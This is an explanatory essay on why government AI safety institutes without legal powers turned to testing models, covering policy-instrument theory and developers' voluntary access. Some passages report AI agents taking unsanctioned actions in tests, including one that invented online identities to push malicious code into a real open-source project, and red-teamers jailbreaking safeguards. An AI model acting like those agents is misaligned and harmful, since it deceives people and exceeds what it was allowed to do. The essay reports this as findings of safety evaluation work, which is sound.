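# Why New AI Agencies Without Legal Powers Turned to Model Testing

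## The new AI institutes and the powers they lacked

AI safety institutes are government-backed technical bodies that study advanced artificial intelligence. Britain launched the first in November 2023, and the United States announced its own the same month. Both recruited specialists to find out what the newest AI models could do. Neither had authority over the companies that built the models, so developers gave them access voluntarily. Both institutes became best known for testing models, which the British one often did before public release. Governments have other ways to act on a risky technology, such as licences, disclosure rules and fines, and people disagree about why testing came first. One explanation is that it suited organisations with technical staff and no legal authority. Others point to the influence of the AI companies, or argue that testing was the most useful thing to do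 at the time.

### What a government test involves

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. The same model can draft a contract, write software and answer questions about chemistry. When connected to tools, it can also work as an "agent", carrying out a task over many steps with little supervision. Its developer trains it on enormous amounts of data rather than programming its abilities one by one, so even the developer has to test the finished model to learn what it can do, and may miss some of its abilities.

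Before the institutes existed, companies did most of this testing internally. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which first housed the UK institute, published the institute's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, in 2023. In it, DSIT complained that no one outside the companies, including governments, could verify the results. It added that only governments could run tests bearing on national security, because they draw on very sensitive knowledge.

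Much of a test consists of capability tasks, in which testers give the model a piece of work and score the result. The UK institute's cybersecurity tasks range from apprentice to expert level. DIGIT, a technology news site, reported that success on the apprentice tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025. It also reported that 2025 was the first year a model completed an expert task, which calls for up to ten years of experience.

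By July 2026 the institute was testing agents with live internet access. According to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Seventeen involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent looked up the maintainers of a real open-source project, invented online identities and tried unsuccessfully to persuade one maintainer to approve malicious code. The testers had turned off the developers' own cyber filters to measure the most the models could do, so the runs are a poor guide to what ordinary customers would see.

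Testers also try to defeat a model's safeguards, the measures a developer adds so that the model refuses dangerous requests. Specialists known as red-teamers play the attacker and look for weaknesses such as a "universal jailbreak", a single method that gets past a model's safety rules across many kinds of request. CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*, an account of the UK institute's first Frontier AI Trends Report, said the time needed to find one had risen from minutes to hours. The red-teamers could still get round every system in some way. Such a test gives an estimate of how much skilled effort an attacker would need, which holds only until someone finds a quicker method.

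Testers need experts to compare scores on either sort of test with what people can do, because the scores mean little without that comparison. A recent example is DualChem, a chemistry benchmark (a standardised test for AI models) that the company Scale AI developed in partnership with the US institute. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that experts selected 600 questions whose answers could serve good or bad ends, and PhD-level evaluators reviewed them. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the set. They were right about half the time, and the best reached roughly 67%. The models' ratings of how serious a question was often differed from the experts', and models that flagged a question as potentially dangerous usually still answered it. Scale kept the questions private because models tend to become overfitted to widely circulated tests.

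DualChem's designers wanted to measure "uplift", the help a model gives a person beyond what that person already knows. A set of questions measures this only indirectly. A more direct method, though slower and more expensive, is to give some novices the model, leave others with their usual sources, and see which group completes the task. Government testers have not settled how best to do this. In November 2026 the US institute used NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) to request public comment on a draft about evaluating uplift.

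Testing a frontier model produces findings but does not grant permission to release it, and the developer decides what to do with the results. A medicines regulator, by contrast, judges its evidence against a legal threshold and can keep a drug off the market. In the institute's founding document, DSIT wrote that the institute would not designate any system as "safe" or take responsibility for release decisions. There was also a technical reason for caution, as DSIT acknowledged that evaluations might not find the limits of a model's abilities. A test can show that a model is capable of something dangerous, but a failure to produce that behaviour doesn't rule it out, because the testers may have prompted the model badly.

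*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Associated Press, ABC News, 2026) draws a contrast with car safety in the United States, where federal researchers crash cars into walls, publish the data and prescribe national standards. The AI institutes took on something like the crash tests but had no authority to prescribe standards.

### From taskforce to institute

In its first year, the UK body was called the Foundation Model Taskforce, then the Frontier AI Taskforce, then the AI Safety Institute, as the Center for AI Safety recounted at the time in *National Institutions for AI Safety*. The last change came on 2 November 2023, at the close of an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. In *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, UK officials presented the change as putting the taskforce on a permanent footing after it had spent four months building its first team.

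The taskforce also lost some of its duties when it became an institute, keeping those most like a laboratory's. Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, reported that its safety research and evaluations moved to the new institute, while finding public-sector uses for AI and strengthening Britain's own AI capabilities stayed in DSIT as policy functions.

The institute's founding document gave it the mission of minimising surprise from rapid advances in AI. Its three functions were to evaluate advanced systems, do basic safety research, and help companies, governments and researchers share information voluntarily. The document also stated that the institute "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation".

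The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, according to its *Fourth progress report*. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference. ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025) gives the official reason as a sharper focus on national security and crime, but the institute gained no new powers.

The American institute grew out of an executive order on AI that President Biden signed in the autumn of 2023. The White House placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a part of the Commerce Department that develops measurement methods and technical standards and does not regulate companies. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. It was renamed again in 2026, after President Trump ordered the government to call AI "super intelligence",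 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The journalist Josh Dinner describes the order's effects inside NASA in *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (2026).

The two bodies look much alike in law but differ greatly in size. ABC News put the US institute's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The British body, the AI Security Institute, has more than 100 technical staff. Two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, signed its *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The American body had no permanent head as of November 2026. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has filled in since then.

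| | UK institute | US institute |
|---|---|---|
| Founded | 2 November 2023, out of a taskforce formed earlier that year | November 2023, following an executive order |
| Legal basis | Government decision; no statute | Executive action; a bill to write it into law was before the House in June 2026 |
| Host department | Cabinet Office, under a transfer announced in July 2026; previously DSIT | Commerce Department, within NIST |
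| Current annual budget | About $80 million, going by the ratio that ABC News gave | $10 million |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | "Tiny", in the word of ABC News; acting director only |
| Powers over developers | None to demand a model, require incident reports or halt a release | None to demand a model; companies share models and details voluntarily |

### Statute, compulsion and influence

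A body can lack a statute, the power to compel, or influence without lacking the other two, but descriptions of the institutes as "powerless" tend to conflate all three.

No Act of Parliament created the UK institute, so ministers can close or reorganise it on their own, which they could not do with a body set up by statute. When the prime minister broke up DSIT in July 2026, the institute moved to the Cabinet Office along with AI strategy, as set out in the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026).

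A statute need not give an institute any power over companies. The Labour government that took office in 2024 promised to put the institute on a statutory footing. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* says the purpose was to strengthen the institute's voluntary collaboration with developers. The government's response separately promised binding rules for the makers of the most powerful models.

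The American bill would also mainly secure the institute's own position. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a committee voted unanimously in June for a text that would write the US institute into law, change its name again and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that sum insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also proposed, and withdrew, an amendment to lift a cap on the number of technical experts the institute could hire. Limits on money and hiring constrain a testing body, but removing them would still leave developers free to refuse testing.

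Power to compel means being able to make a company do something it would rather not do, such as hand over a model, report an accident or delay a release. The government could hold such a power even if the institute never got a statute of its own. In October 2026 the UK government tabled a clause to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, legislation meant to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reported that the clause would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. The institute would be an obvious choice to carry out the tests.

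British testing currently depends on developers' consent. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in July that legislation might eventually form part of the government's approach. As eWeek noted, he also pointed out that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI already gave the institute access to their recent core models before deployment. In October Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary". In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), he said developers should not release a system whose risks they could not adequately control, but this is advice and leaves the judgement to them.

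The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found this inadequate in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). It named ten gaps in the UK's framework, including the lack of statutory powers to obtain models and to restrict or halt deployment. Less than three weeks later, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), he argued that Britain might lose access to technology developed overseas if it regulated alone. This is in tension with the October clause, though the two positions may be compatible, since a discretionary power to inspect models is narrower than a duty on every developer to submit them. The government has not yet said clearly which it wants.

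In September 2026, President Trump asked the leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. As of early November, his administration had not said how it would monitor the result.

The UK institute plainly has influence, though influence is harder to measure than legal power. DSIT reported in July 2026 that the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Narayan said it works directly with developers to find and fix weaknesses before models are widely used. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities before deployment and say that AI safety non-profits around the world have adopted its testing software.

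It has also been represented at the centre of government. Until the end of September 2026, its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced a further advisory post for her when she stepped back from both jobs.

Most of this evidence concerns what the institute examined and found. It does not show how often a developer delayed or changed a release because of a finding, and nothing obliges a developer to do either. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted that when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety, voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the company will act. Cavanaugh and Camilleri see an earlier risk, which is that the institute's whole way of working depends on access that companies grant out of goodwill.

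The US institute's influence is even harder to judge because it has stopped publishing its assessments. In August 2026, members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the institute's officials to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that findings could now be softened to suit the technology industry. Other observers think that being closer to the president could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money, neither of which would require a change in the law.

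## The argument from institutional fit

An agency that cannot give a company orders has to work by means that need none. One explanation for the rise of testing starts from that observation. A policy instrument is a means by which government acts on a problem, such as a licence, a subsidy or a test, and "institutional fit" is the match between what an instrument requires and what an agency has. The full argument has five premises:

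1. The new bodies had money and political backing, but no legal powers and little time.
2. Testing needed only the developers' consent, specialist staff and computing.
3. The main alternatives needed more.
4. This difference decided the choice of testing. Persuasion by the industry did not, and neither did any proof that testing worked best.
5. Once testing had begun, the staff, tools and agreements that came with it kept it in place.

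This version of the argument is a reconstruction from claims that different people made for different purposes. Cavanaugh and Camilleri support part of the first premise by attributing the UK institute's reliance on goodwill to its lack of legal power. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee comes close to the second premise when it attributes the institute's work so far to voluntary cooperation and access to talent. Political scientists who study how policies entrench themselves support the fifth, though they were not writing about AI. None of these writers claims that testing prevailed because the alternatives needed more. That claim turns a description of the institutes into an explanation of their choice, and it needs the most defending.

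The opening premise fits Britain better than the United States. In the UK institute's founding document, DSIT cited an initial £100 million for the taskforce and promised to maintain its 2024–25 funding each year for the rest of the decade. The institute would have to show that it still needed the money, which gave it a reason to prefer work with early, visible results. The US institute also tests models, on $10 million a year. Perhaps testing needs less money than the premise implies, or partners make up the difference, as Scale AI did with the DualChem benchmark.

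### Hood's four resources

To compare what instruments require, one needs a list of what governments have. The British political scientist Christopher Hood supplied the best-known list in *The Tools of Government*, first published in 1983. Howlett, Mukherjee and Woo (2018), in *Thirty years of instrument research*, recount that many earlier schemes ranked instruments by how much coercion they involved, and that critics found coercion very hard to measure. Hood instead grouped instruments by the resource on which each depends. Helen Margetts, who updated the book with Hood, later defined the four resources in a lecture, and ICTlogy (2007) published notes of it:

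- **Information**, which Hood called "nodality", comes from a position at the centre of social and informational networks.
- **Authority** is the legal or official power to demand, forbid, guarantee or adjudicate.
- **Money**, or "treasure", covers funds and anything else that a government can exchange for what it wants.
- **Organisation** is a stock of people with skills, along with land, buildings, computers and equipment. It lets a government act directly.

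Governments use each of the four resources to find out what is happening in society and to change it, which makes eight categories of tools. Hood called the tools for finding out "detectors" and the tools for changing things "effectors". For example, a legal duty to report accidents is a detector that uses authority, and a subsidy for safety research is an effector that uses money.

Testing a model before release is mainly a way to gather information using an institute's own staff and equipment (in Hood's terms, a detector that relies on organisation), which suits a body whose stated mission is to minimise surprise. It has an effect only if the institute tells a developer about a weakness and the developer repairs it. The book chapter *All tools are informational now* (2022) argues more generally that even a law or a tax works only when the people it targets hear about it, so instruments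 differ less than Hood's categories suggest. But the institutes, unlike a regulator, cannot penalise a developer that ignores what they report.

The four resources do not include political backing or the developer's consent, both of which mattered a great deal to the institutes. Howlett and colleagues mention a rival list, which the American policy scholar Eugene Bardach drew up in 1980, that includes political support, money, administrative competence and creative leadership. A government does not possess the developer's consent and has to obtain it. Britain obtained it through its prime minister, who announced in 2023 that the leading companies had pledged to give the taskforce priority access to their systems. The founding document said only that the government would "seek" the same access for the institute.

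Hood's scheme is also limited because it leaves out institutions and treats a government as a single actor. Howlett and colleagues report that Hood later acknowledged doing this deliberately. A government always has some authority, even when one of its agencies has none. Ministers could have asked Parliament to give the UK institute powers, or given the job to an existing regulator. The institute's lack of authority was therefore a decision that needs its own explanation.

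### Testing against the alternatives

The table applies Hood's scheme to eight ways of acting on advanced AI. Licensing would require a developer to get a permit before releasing a model. Incident reporting collects accounts of accidents and misuse. Liability makes a company pay for harm its product causes, and inspection means examining a developer's premises, records and practices. Hood did not rate any of these himself, and the ratings are judgements about what each instrument needs to work at all. The last column adds consent, which his scheme leaves out.

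| Instrument | Information | Authority | Money | Organisation | Developer's consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Helpful | Not needed | Essential | Essential | Essential |
| Licensing | Essential | Essential | Helpful | Essential | Not needed |
| Mandatory incident reporting | Helpful | Essential | Helpful | Essential | Not needed |
| Voluntary incident reporting | Essential | Not needed | Helpful | A small office | Essential for developers' own reports |
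| Liability | Helpful | Essential, but courts and lawmakers hold it | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Inspection of developers | Helpful | Essential, unless the company agrees | Helpful | Essential | Essential without legal powers |
| Review of AI products in use | Helpful | Not needed | Essential | Essential | Not needed for products on public sale |
| Published guidance | Essential | Not needed | Helpful | A small office | Needed only for companies to follow it |

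Licensing and mandatory reporting support the claim that the alternatives to testing needed more legal authority. An agency can refuse a permit or punish a company for hiding an accident only if a law allows it. Liability also depends on legal authority, but courts apply it, usually after an injured person sues. An institute could give expert evidence in such a case, but it could hardly have made liability its own line of work, even with a statute.

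Voluntary incident reporting is much harder to reconcile with the claim. It requires an office that people trust and a way to send it information, and it can start without a team of machine-learning researchers or a supercomputer. In the founding document, DSIT proposed that the institute support a process for academics and the public to report harms and vulnerabilities in AI systems already in use, and another for AI companies to disclose information to the bodies responsible for public safety, where existing regulators did not already provide one. It noted that several of its proposals for sharing information had parallels in cybersecurity, nuclear power and food safety. Competition law and worries about intellectual property limited what the companies could tell one another, so DSIT thought the institute could act as a trusted intermediary.

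Publishing guidance takes even fewer resources, and both governments have done it. Britain had issued a paper on emerging safety processes for frontier AI by the time its institute opened, and the US institute is part of NIST, a standards body. Institutional fit can explain why a body without legal powers would publish guidance, set up a reporting channel and run tests, but not why the tests became much better known than the rest.

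Reviewing products already in use poses a different problem for the argument, because it suits an agency with few resources and no legal powers better than testing before release does. Anyone can open an account with a public chatbot and question it, subject to the company's terms of use. In April 2024 the AI Security Institute ran a baseline exercise on publicly available language models, covering cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards and autonomous action. It found that even basic jailbreaks could defeat the safeguards. A developer's cooperation still gives testers much that they couldn't otherwise get, such as a version of the model with its filters switched off. But an agency that wanted only to avoid depending on companies would have concentrated on products it could buy. The institute's effort to see models before release must have had some other motive, and an obvious one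 is that a developer can fix a fault more easily before the public has the model.

Inspection raises a similar difficulty. A company that lends a model to testers could also let inspectors read its safety records or watch how it trains a system, and if the company consents, inspection requires no more legal power than testing does. If companies agree to testing but resist inspection, the difference lies in what they are willing to concede, which is the starting point for an explanation based on developer influence.

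A defender of the argument could reply that an instrument may suit an agency because it uses what the agency has in abundance, as well as because it avoids what the agency lacks. Writing guidance and answering a reporting line would have left most of a well-funded research team idle. This reply is fair if the team came before the decision to test models. However, DSIT said that evaluations depend on people and computing, and the taskforce recruited researchers when evaluation was already one of its duties. If the government hired specialists because it had decided to test models, their presence cannot explain that decision.

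Another reply is that the institutes would have learned less from voluntary reports than from testing. Companies have little reason to report bad news, whereas a tester gathers the evidence directly. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents, although it said the same about access to models before release. The reply may well be right, but anyone who makes it concedes the main point, because preferring testing for its better evidence is an argument from the merits of testing.

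The third premise therefore holds for binding instruments but not for voluntary ones. A lack of legal powers can explain why the institutes' work did not include licensing, but it is not enough to explain how they chose among the voluntary instruments.

### How fit could have caused the choice

Even if testing had fitted better than every alternative, that would not show that anyone chose it for that reason. A functional explanation accounts for something by its useful effects. A biologist can say that polar bears are white because whiteness hides them from seals, and this explanation works because there is a known mechanism: bears that blended in caught more food and left more cubs. A functional explanation of a government agency's choice also needs a mechanism.

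Pierson (2005), in *The Study of Policy Development*, describes analysts who take existing policies and work backwards to the reasons for their form. He considers this a reasonable place to start, but one with serious limitations. For the institutes, the main hazard is that almost any arrangement that lasts will suit the organisation that runs it, so a match is easy to find afterwards. In an earlier article, *The Limits of Design*, Pierson accepts that an institution's effects may help explain why it exists, but only if conditions were favourable when people designed it, or if its surroundings encourage learning or competition.

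The simplest mechanism is that officials chose testing deliberately. They would have listed the possible instruments, seen that several required an Act of Parliament or of Congress, and settled on testing because it did not. To do this, they would have needed to know roughly what each instrument involved and have enough freedom to choose between them. Neither condition is certain for 2023, when the taskforce had just built its first team and testing methods were still new.

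The founding document does not list a lack of legal powers among its reasons for choosing evaluations. DSIT wrote that safety research by developers had no common standard of quality, that governments should offer evaluations free of commercial pressure, and that they could regulate well only if they understood the technology better. Officials may have left out a reason that made the new body look weak, so the omission is little evidence against the argument from fit. A stronger objection is that DSIT called a better understanding of advanced AI "the first step", which would then inform the regulatory framework. If ministers meant this, they decided to study the models first and created a body without powers because study did not require any. The choice of testing would then explain the lack of powers, which is the reverse of what the argument claims.

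A second possible mechanism does not require officials to make such a comparison. In a 1984 book on how issues reach the political agenda, the political scientist John Kingdon observed that people often promote a solution before anyone has identified the problem it will solve. He distinguished three streams: defining problems, developing policy solutions, and politics. A policy advances when the three come together. Béland and Howlett, in *How Solutions Chase Problems*, point out that this contradicts the usual picture, in which governments diagnose a problem and then design a remedy. In their view, much of policymaking consists of matching newly defined problems to solutions that people have been advocating elsewhere.

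This describes AI testing in 2023 quite well. When ministers wanted to act, evaluations of the most advanced models already existed, mostly inside the AI companies. A government could hire people who knew the methods and begin within months, whereas a licensing regime would have had to wait for legislation. Proposals that needed a bill could have dropped out without anyone writing down that testing fitted best. Of the mechanisms that could rescue the argument, this one requires the least from the people involved and is the most plausible.

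Kingdon's account leaves open who had kept the solution ready and why ministers heard about it. If the companies had promoted testing because it left release decisions with them, then the agencies' lack of powers and the developers' influence would both help explain its adoption. If independent researchers had promoted it because early tests had revealed things that nobody knew, then the merits of testing would be part of the explanation.

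The institutes could also have arrived at activities that suited them by trying several and keeping those that succeeded. DSIT allowed for this when it wrote that the institute would adjust its activities to have the most impact in a fast-moving field. This process might explain why testing outgrew the planned exchange of information, but not how testing began, since evaluations came first among the institute's three functions on the day it opened.

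The spread of institutes to other countries is weaker evidence of survival than it first appears. The AI Security Institute counted ten equivalent bodies in an international network shortly before the network's first meeting, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that Britain often helped to set up the later ones. We can learn little from a copy about what an independent experiment would have found. The case for fit would be much stronger if ten governments had experimented separately and all arrived at testing.

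### Why testing stayed

The fifth premise concerns what happens after a choice, which political scientists study as "policy feedback". A policy can change people's interests and habits in ways that make it harder to remove. Pierson illustrates this with Eric Patashnik's comparison of large American reforms that had surprised observers by defeating powerful interests. Airline deregulation lasted, but the Tax Reform Act of 1986, which simplified the tax code, was gradually undone as the interests it had defeated regained influence. Patashnik concluded that a reform survives partly by weakening the old interests and partly by leading people to adapt to it, which gives it new supporters.

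Choosing an instrument can create supporters for it. Howlett and colleagues give the example of a tax incentive, whose beneficiaries then press for it to continue. Scholars use the term "instrument constituencies" for groups that form around one technique of government and promote it regardless of the problem at hand. Voß and Simons, in *Instrument constituencies*, describe experts and specialised organisations that are committed to an instrument and also earn their living from it. These groups can outlast a single policy and operate across borders. In the journal *Intersections*, Piross notes that governments may get too much of the favoured instrument because the experts pay less attention to alternatives.

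AI testing has acquired much of such a constituency. The AI Security Institute signed an agreement with its American counterpart, and the two have run joint tests. Several other national institutes now use the Institute's open-source testing software, Inspect. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want Inspect to become the industry standard, and they argue that a pool of workers trained on it would give British firms an advantage. They also describe a wider British industry that checks AI systems, including firms such as Apollo Research and Faculty AI, and credit it with 12,500 jobs. People who have learned one set of tools, and companies that sell services based on it, have good reason to want testing to continue.

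Governments have also turned to testing when new problems appeared. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reports that the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing in August, weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies. This fits Kingdon's pattern of an existing solution meeting a new problem. But testing for hacking ability is also a sensible response to a hacking incident, so the merits of testing could also explain the decision.

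This reasoning has limits. Béland and Howlett added cases from social insurance and pension reform to earlier research, which had looked for instrument constituencies mainly in emissions trading and conservation credits, but they acknowledged that the evidence was still thin. AI testing also depends on access to models, which its supporters do not control. In September 2026 the UK institute lost access to new models for 17 days after a request from the White House, and shared software could not have replaced them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who think highly of the institute's testing, now want it to develop other work partly for that reason.

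This kind of feedback would have occurred regardless of why the agencies first chose testing, so evidence that testing has become entrenched supports the fifth premise but neither supports nor weakens the fourth.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Institutional fit, developer influence and the merits of testing could each explain why institutes without legal powers test models. Comparing these explanations therefore requires evidence on which their predictions differ.

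| Evidence | If fit decided | If developer influence decided | If merits decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies that have legal powers | They rely on those powers and test less | They too favour instruments that cost companies little | They test as well, and use their powers to obtain models |
| Alternatives that need no statute | Institutes adopt them as readily as testing | Institutes neglect those that companies dislike | Institutes neglect those that yield poor evidence |
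| Government records from 2023 | Officials drop alternatives because they need legislation | Officials drop alternatives because companies object | Officials compare what each instrument would reveal |
| An institute gains legal powers | Its work shifts towards inspection and enforcement | Companies resist, and testing stays voluntary where they succeed | Testing continues, with compulsory access |
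| An institute loses access to models | It turns to work that needs no consent | It softens its demands to regain access | It finds other ways to test, such as after release |

Agencies with legal powers should be an especially informative comparison. If they test as eagerly as the institutes do, a lack of powers cannot be the main reason for testing. The comparison needs care because agencies with powers often differ in other ways too, such as their age, staff and the technology they oversee.

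Political scientists use process tracing to gather evidence from within a single case. The researcher follows a sequence of events closely and looks for evidence that would distinguish between competing explanations. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, sorts such evidence by whether an explanation must pass a given test to survive and whether passing is enough to confirm it.

An explanation must pass a "hoop test" to remain viable. For example, a murder suspect must have been in the city on the day of the crime. Being elsewhere clears her, but being in the city does little to show guilt, because thousands of innocent people were there too. In a "smoking-gun test", finding the suspect over the body with a smoking gun in her hand is strong evidence of guilt, but failing to find her there does not show that she is innocent. Collier also describes "straw-in-the-wind" evidence,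 which makes an explanation only slightly more or less likely, and "doubly decisive" evidence, which confirms one explanation and eliminates the others.

The argument from fit passes an easy hoop test, since both institutes lacked legal powers when they began testing. Passing it does little to weaken the rival explanations, whose supporters accept the same fact. A harder test is whether the people who chose testing saw the need for legislation as an obstacle. The argument would fail if records showed that ministers had a bill ready and the votes to pass it, but still preferred a voluntary testing body.

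Strong evidence for institutional fit would be a 2023 memo in which an official rejected licensing or compulsory reporting because the new body had no statute and no time to wait for one. Strong evidence for developer influence would be a record of officials abandoning a workable alternative, such as voluntary incident reporting, after a company objected. For the merits of testing, it would be an options paper that ranked the instruments by the quality of their evidence and that ministers read before deciding. DSIT's founding document resembles such a paper in places, but it announces a decision already taken. It is only weak evidence for the merits explanation, because governments tend to publish creditable reasons for their decisions whatever their actual motives.

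Real documents are rarely as conclusive as these examples. The official who wrote the memo might have had no say in the decision, or might have been justifying one that ministers had already made. James Mahoney, a political scientist who writes on research methods, notes that hoop and smoking-gun tests become straw-in-the-wind tests when there is real doubt about what the evidence establishes.

The explanations may also be compatible. In a 2019 addendum to his article, Collier endorsed the work of Sherry Zaks, who showed that rival explanations do not always exclude one another. For instance, lack of powers could have ruled out licensing and compulsory reporting, and the companies' preferences could then have led agencies to choose testing over voluntary inspection. A memo confirming the first step would not confirm the second, so the evidence has to address each step separately.

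## Access by consent

The second premise of the argument from fit is that testing needed only the developers' consent, specialist staff and computing. A government can hire the staff and buy the computing, but it has to persuade developers to consent. When the UK institute opened, nobody knew whether companies would hand over unreleased models to a body that could not compel them to, and for several months most did not.

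### From Bletchley to the first joint tests

On 2 November 2023, the last day of the Bletchley summit, a group of governments and AI companies agreed that governments should help to test the next generation of models before and after release. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The agreement did not specify how long testers would have or how much of a model they would see, so each company could decide later what it had promised. There was no penalty for withholding a model.

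In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading developers had still not given the UK institute their newest models before release. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that such testing was a good idea but very hard to carry out. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, complained that companies could not go through a separate process in every country, and said that Meta dealt mainly with the US institute. Both men objected to the work involved, which grows with every government that wants to do its own testing, rather than to testing itself.

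Access improved in the summer of 2024. Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the UK institute before launching it in June, and the institute shared its results with its American counterpart. On 29 August, the US institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that covered access to major new models before and after release. In October, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) reported that both institutes had built a productive relationship with the leading companies and had private access to their latest models. It added that only the UK institute had published significant work on concrete evaluations.

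The two institutes then jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in October 2024, and OpenAI's o1, which came out in full that December. They tested both models' abilities in biology, hacking and software development, using question sets and tasks in which the model worked as an agent with tools, and compared the scores with those of earlier models. On the US institute's 40 public hacking challenges, Claude solved 32.5%, o1 solved 45%, and the best earlier model solved 35%. The institutes also tested Claude's safeguards and could routinely get round the version Anthropic had given them, often with jailbreaks that anyone could find online.

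The institutes did not publish how many days they had for testing. They wrote that their time and resources were limited, and that more of either might have broadened the findings. Both reports appeared after the models were released, about four weeks later for Claude and two for o1, so outsiders could not have used them to argue for a delay.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, count the two institutes' tests among the few examples of deeper access for outsiders, along with pilots by private evaluators. Even the deepest access they knew of was modest. Testers queried a model through an interface, sometimes using a version trained without refusals, and could see some of its written reasoning and a few internal documents. In one case they interviewed a member of staff. They relied on the company's private assurances for the rest.

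### How long and how deep

A developer that consents to a test also decides what the test can include. Brundage and colleagues classify access by what testers can see. With "black-box" access, testers send the model inputs and read its outputs. "Grey-box" access adds a partial view of how the model works, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. "White-box" access lets testers see the model's internal activity and its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Most outside evaluators get only black-box access, and many get no more access than an ordinary customer.

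Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that testers who can only question a model can miss a dangerous ability that further training on a small set of examples would bring out, because the model accepts far more possible inputs than anyone can try. Developers also have reasons for caution. An evaluator who can read the model's probabilities may be able to work out its size and architecture, which are trade secrets, and someone who has studied its safety filters knows how to defeat them. The paper suggests that companies could limit these risks by keeping the model on their own servers or inviting testers on site.

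Evaluators are often as short of time as they are of access. The UK institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which is part of a regime with legal powers, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most models. Charnock and his co-authors argue that in three weeks or less, evaluators can find obvious weaknesses but usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones. Longer testing occupies the developer's staff and may delay a launch. The model may also change so much in four weeks that the evaluators will have studied a different one.

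Brundage and colleagues list more mundane problems: strict limits on how many questions an evaluator may send, faults that appear only after hours of testing, and mid-test updates that invalidate earlier results. A provider's servers sometimes switch to a weaker version of the model when they are busy, without notice. These problems can arise without bad faith, but a tester with no rights under a contract or statute can do little except complain.

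A company can also withhold a model until it is on sale. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. Two weeks later, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had previously given Gemini models to the UK institute for evaluation but would not say whether either government institute had received this one. Google eventually told Time magazine that the UK institute had received the model only after the release. The year before, at a summit in Seoul, Google had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises about safety and transparency. A group of British lawmakers wrote to the company calling its conduct "a troubling breach of trust", according to a second report by Fortune (2025). Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its public commitments.

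The British government's response was mild. In a written question in July, a member of Parliament asked whether Google had complied. The minister Feryal Clark answered that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements, and that the institute was discussing safety frameworks with all the major developers. Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025) records the exchange. By July 2026 Google DeepMind was again giving the institute its models before release. A company could evidently skip a test and return to the arrangement later without formal penalty.

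Consent has also been uneven across the industry. OpenAI and Anthropic have lasting relationships with the institutes and with private evaluators. Brundage and colleagues found Meta, Mistral and xAI less consistent, and knew of no Chinese model that outsiders had tested before release. Governments therefore learn most from voluntary testing about the companies most willing to be examined, which may not be the ones that pose the greatest danger.

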